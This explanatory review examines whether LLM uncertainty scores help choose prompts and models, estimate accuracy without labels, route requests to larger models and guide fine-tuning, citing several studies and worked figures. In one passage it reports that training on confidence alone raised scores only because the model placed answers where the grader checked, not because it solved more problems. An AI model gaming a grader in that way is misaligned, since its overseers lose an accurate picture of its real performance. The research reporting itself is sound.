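When two prompts are known to have similar success rates, uncertainty can help decide between them. Whether high uncertainty identifies the errors matters more than the average uncertainty. Suppose each prompt gets 80 of 100 requests right, and people can review the 25 most uncertain answers. If prompt A's errors are about as uncertain as its correct answers, review catches about 5 of the 20 errors and leaves 15 among the other 75 answers, an error rate of 20%. If review catches 15 of prompt B's errors, only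 5 remain among the other 75, an error rate of 6.7%. Prompt B is then the better choice, even if its average uncertainty is higher.

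## Does lower uncertainty mean a more suitable model?

Lower uncertainty tends to go with higher accuracy when models differ widely in ability, but it is a poor way to choose between models of similar ability. Nobody has shown that it helps developers decide when to fine-tune. Choosing a model and deciding when to fine-tune were the other two uses that Mohanty hoped for in 2023.

A model can also be more accurate than another but have uncertainty scores that are worse at flagging its errors. Suppose model A is right on 90% of requests and its uncertainty scores have an AUROC of 0.60, while model B is right on 60% with an AUROC of 0.85. The table shows the error rate among the remaining answers when a system withholds the most uncertain ones, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

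| Share of requests answered | Error rate, model A | Error rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| 20% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 5.4% | 2.8% |

Model A is the better choice unless the system can withhold more than about three quarters of its answers. Average uncertainty can't determine which model is better, because these error rates depend only on the order of each model's scores.

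### Why raw scores don't compare across models

Models divide text into tokens differently, which changes any score averaged over tokens. Suppose two models are equally unsure of an answer, each giving "Washington" a probability of 0.7 and "Jefferson" 0.3. If one model's vocabulary has a single token for each name, the mean token entropy of the name is 0.61 nats. If the other model splits each name into three tokens and only the first is uncertain, the mean is 0.20 nats.

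Semantic entropy avoids this problem but depends on the sampling temperature. Providers choose different defaults, and the setting has no effect on some commercial models, so a developer can't always compare two models at the same temperature.

Post-training is harder to correct for, because it can narrow a model's outputs without teaching it anything new. Many developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. This training often causes entropy collapse, in which nearly all the probability ends up on a few tokens, and *SCARL* (October 2026) calls the effect well documented. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that if nothing in the training keeps entropy up, the best possible result puts all the probability on one correct response, even if the model could solve the problem in other ways. *Revisiting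 Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe collapse were worse calibrated.

Such training can still make a model more useful. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Yue and colleagues in which the training raised the share of math and coding problems that models solved on the first attempt, but not the share they solved within many attempts. A model that solves a problem in 30% of attempts already has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Training that raises the 30% to 90% makes a single answer much more likely to be correct and lowers the entropy, even though the model could already solve the problem.

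### Ranking models by uncertainty

*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is an early large comparison of open models on five tasks, each with 10,000 six-option multiple-choice questions. It measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, which returns a set of options instead of one answer. A larger average set means more uncertainty. One version of the method uses labelled questions to find a probability cut-off such that the options above it include the right answer at least 90% of the time. If the cut-off is 0.15 and a model gives the six options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the set has two options.

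For 11 models with 6 to 14 billion parameters, the rankings by accuracy and by set size nearly agreed. The rank correlation was 0.97 for averages over all five tasks and 0.81 to 0.95 on single tasks. This fits the theory of Zhang, Verma and colleagues, in which a better model adds less entropy to its responses. But some pairs came out in the wrong order:

| Task | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
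|---|---|---|
| Predicting what happens next | Qwen-14B: 91.0% right, 2.02 options | Yi-6B: 76.5% right, 1.88 options |
| Choosing a summary | InternLM-7B: 34.4% right, 4.47 options | Falcon-7B: 24.7% right, 3.92 options |
| Choosing a reply in a dialogue | InternLM-7B: 43.7% right, 3.63 options | MPT-7B: 24.4% right, 3.59 options |

A developer who chose Yi-6B over Qwen-14B for its smaller sets would have lost 14.5 percentage points of accuracy. Post-training didn't always lower this kind of uncertainty. The chat versions of Llama 2 had larger sets than the base models.

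The close overall agreement also results partly from how the sets are constructed. If a model often gives the right answer a low probability, the cut-off has to fall and the sets grow, so set size reflects accuracy on the labelled questions. Entropy has no such correction, because swapping the probabilities of a right and a wrong option leaves it unchanged. When Ye and colleagues used entropy to set the size of InternLM-7B's sets on general-knowledge questions, the sets contained the right answer only 83.4% of the time, compared with 90.7% for conformal prediction. The 5,000 labelled questions they used per task are also enough to measure accuracy directly, to within about 1.4 percentage points.

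Later work tried to rank models without labels. *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (Guo, Tsai and Lin, 2025) describes each model and each task with four numbers. To get them, a program has the model reword a question, clarify it, answer it and check its answer, and repeats this chain several times.

| Part of the profile | How the program measures it |
|---|---|
| Surface form | How far the rewordings differ in their words from the original |
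| Ambiguity | How much the clarifications change the meaning |
| Knowledge | Entropy of the checked answers |
| Execution | How far the answers shift after checking |

The program picks the model whose profile is least like the task's, on the reasoning that such a model is less prone to the kinds of uncertainty the task causes. Guo and colleagues tested this on five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets. They scored each ranking by NDCG, which is 1 for a perfect order and gives the top places the most weight. The profile-based rankings averaged 0.899 and random orders 0.844, so the method closed about a third of the gap between a random order and a perfect one. They didn't compare it with an obvious alternative, such as putting the largest model first. Their profiles also showed no clear difference between small and large models, which weakens the case for judging a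 model's ability by its uncertainty.

*Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (2025) ranks models by a consistency score. On Banking77, a set of customer messages to sort by topic, the results were mixed:

| Model | Consistency score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 5.34 | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.46 | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 65.8% |
| Llama 8B | 0.68 | 33.1% |

The score identified the weakest model and led to a good choice. But Gemini's score was nearly four times GPT-3.5's even though their accuracy was almost the same, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini had similar scores but differed by eight points in accuracy.

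### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer may want to estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled requests. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) stresses that any such estimate depends on assumptions, because the same answers could in principle all be correct or all be wrong.

One could assume that agreement between samples matches the chance of being right. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains a confidence predictor on whether pairs of responses agree, without correctness labels. Across 36 combinations of model and question set, both agreement and the predictor's confidence tracked accuracy. An estimate based on agreement would be too high if the model repeated the same error across samples.

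Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, use labels from some tasks to estimate accuracy on others. They summarise the token entropies of each response in a few statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, and a small classifier turns these into a probability of success. The average probability over a set of responses is the estimated accuracy. They built a separate classifier for each of nine open models, so they did not compare raw entropy between models.

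After training on one easy and one very hard set of math problems, the classifier estimated accuracy on eight other math and science sets with an average error of 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini, 7 to 9 points for six models, and 13 and 15 points for the other two. Estimates with errors of this size can help find a subject on which a model does badly, but they are not accurate enough to choose between two models a few points apart. Across all the training sets tried, a simpler method had a median error of 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier. It sets a cut-off on maximum entropy so that the share of labelled answers below the cut-off equals the share of labelled answers that are correct, then uses the share of new answers below the cut-off as its accuracy estimate.

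The estimates could be good even when the classifier barely ranked individual answers, probably because errors in single predictions cancel out in the average.

For open-ended chat, the method worked on only four of nine models. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained it on quality scores from a judge, GPT-5.4 mini, and predicted the average score for each of 11 kinds of request. The predictions' correlation with the judge's scores was 0.79 to 0.91 for those four models. For the other five it was between −0.22 and 0.54, and none of those correlations was clearly different from zero. They can't explain why the models differ, and they recommend retraining whenever the prompt format or temperature changes.

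### Passing hard requests to a larger model

A developer can use a small model to answer first and pass its most uncertain requests to a larger one. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Ramírez, Birch and Titov as showing that such a two-tier system is effective. Whether it saves money depends on the price difference between the models and on how the system measures uncertainty.

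In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the small model is right on 800 overall but on only 230 of the 400 most uncertain. A larger model might cost ten times as much per response and be right on 900, including 310 of those 400.

| Strategy | Right answers | Cost (small-model responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 800 | 1,000 |
| Random 400 to the large model | 840 | 4,600 |
| Most uncertain 400 to the large model | 880 | 5,000 |
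| The same, with ten samples per request | 880 | 14,000 |
| Large model only | 900 | 10,000 |

With a score that needs only one response, such as sequence probability, the system gets most of the larger model's accuracy at half the cost. Drawing ten samples per request makes the system more expensive than sending every request to the larger model. At these prices, sampling saves money only with five samples or fewer.

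The gain comes from requests that the large model gets right and the small one gets wrong. If both models fail on the same requests, using even a perfect uncertainty score to send them to the large model would only use more compute without fixing the failures.

### Does high uncertainty mean that a model needs fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning might help if a model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or practice, but not if the question is unclear. A single score can't separate these causes, so Taparia and colleagues split uncertainty into three parts. They measure each part as the semantic entropy of five answers, varying one thing at a time. They measure input uncertainty from answers to five rewordings of the question, and decoding uncertainty from five random samples. For knowledge uncertainty, they fine-tuned five copies of the model with different random seeds and took one answer from each.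 They suggest adding training data when knowledge uncertainty is high and changing the sampling method when decoding uncertainty is high, in addition to clarifying questions and retrieval.

The table shows how well each part predicted wrong answers, by AUROC.

| Model and questions | Input | Knowledge | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
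| Llama 3 8B, grade-school math | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| Gemma 3 27B, grade-school math | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The knowledge part, the one most relevant to fine-tuning, did no better than chance in three of four cases. The five copies began from the same model and had one light round of training on the same data, so they probably gave nearly identical answers, including the same wrong ones. The input part may measure sensitivity to wording more than ambiguity, because a faithful rewording of an ambiguous question is just as ambiguous.

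Neither this split nor the uncertainty profiles have been shown to predict gains from fine-tuning. Taparia and colleagues fine-tuned models only to measure disagreement and didn't report whether accuracy rose. Guo and colleagues found that the knowledge and execution parts were usually lower on easier questions and suggested that better models could reduce them, but didn't train any models to test this.

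The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict, with little compute, which models improve most when trained on math problems with correct answers. They first trained each model to agree with its own majority answer, and counted the steps until it collapsed, meaning that its rewards almost never matched the correct ones. Across seven models from three families, those that took longer to collapse improved more when trained with correct answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models in full. They say the test needs no labels, but they detect collapse by comparing the rewards with correct answers, so a developer without labels would need another sign of collapse.

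They also concluded that a model's entropy before training isn't enough to predict its gains. Zhang and colleagues came closer to Mohanty's idea when they blended a base model with its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends with an initial entropy of 0.49 or more improved when trained to be more confident, while those at 0.44 or below barely improved. The result covers only one model family and an unusual kind of training. A small trial of fine-tuning, scored on held-out requests, is still the only direct test.

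### Training a model to be certain

If low uncertainty caused success, training a model to be more certain would make it more accurate. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) trains a model this way, using negative mean token entropy as the only reward, so the training doesn't use correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues found that rewards of this kind usually helped base models for about 20 training steps and then hurt them. They examined Qwen2.5-3B's answers to about 500 competition math problems:

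| Training steps | Right answers | Right and in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 260 |
| 20 | 289 | 288 |
| 40 | 235 | 261 |

The last row can't be correct as printed, because it lists more answers as both right and well formatted than as right overall. The paper's count of wrong answers at step 40 is also 261, so the two totals may be swapped. The early rows are consistent and explain the apparent gain. After 20 steps, the model solved no more problems than before, but it put its answers where the grader checked for them.

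The paper's breakdown of the answers at step 40 also adds up to 261 right and 235 wrong. By that count, the model solved 28 fewer problems than at step 20.

Zhang and colleagues link the decline to words such as "but" and "wait", which often have high entropy because they mark a change of direction in the reasoning. In Qwen3-1.7B's responses, the frequency of such words fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. With fewer of them, the model more often kept to its first idea, whether or not it was correct.

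He and colleagues explain why these rewards can't correct a model's beliefs. If training rewards the majority answer, which starts with probability *p*, a full update changes that probability to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where *β* controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With *β* = 1, an answer that starts at 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 in three updates. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't contain the correct answer, so a wrong majority grows just as fast as a right one. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25 single problems, the model's most likely answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, it became more certain of what it already preferred.

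On a large set of problems, all five rewards tested raised accuracy at first and lowered it later, in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Accuracy declined more slowly with majority voting, but it still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, even with the most stable settings.

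Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided the collapse. In one run, the majority answer was wrong on almost all of the 32 training problems, and the model became certain of those wrong answers while still improving on other math tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026), a survey, says entropy rewards help only if the base model already gives good solutions a useful share of its probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the task. Developers need labelled answers to check the second condition.
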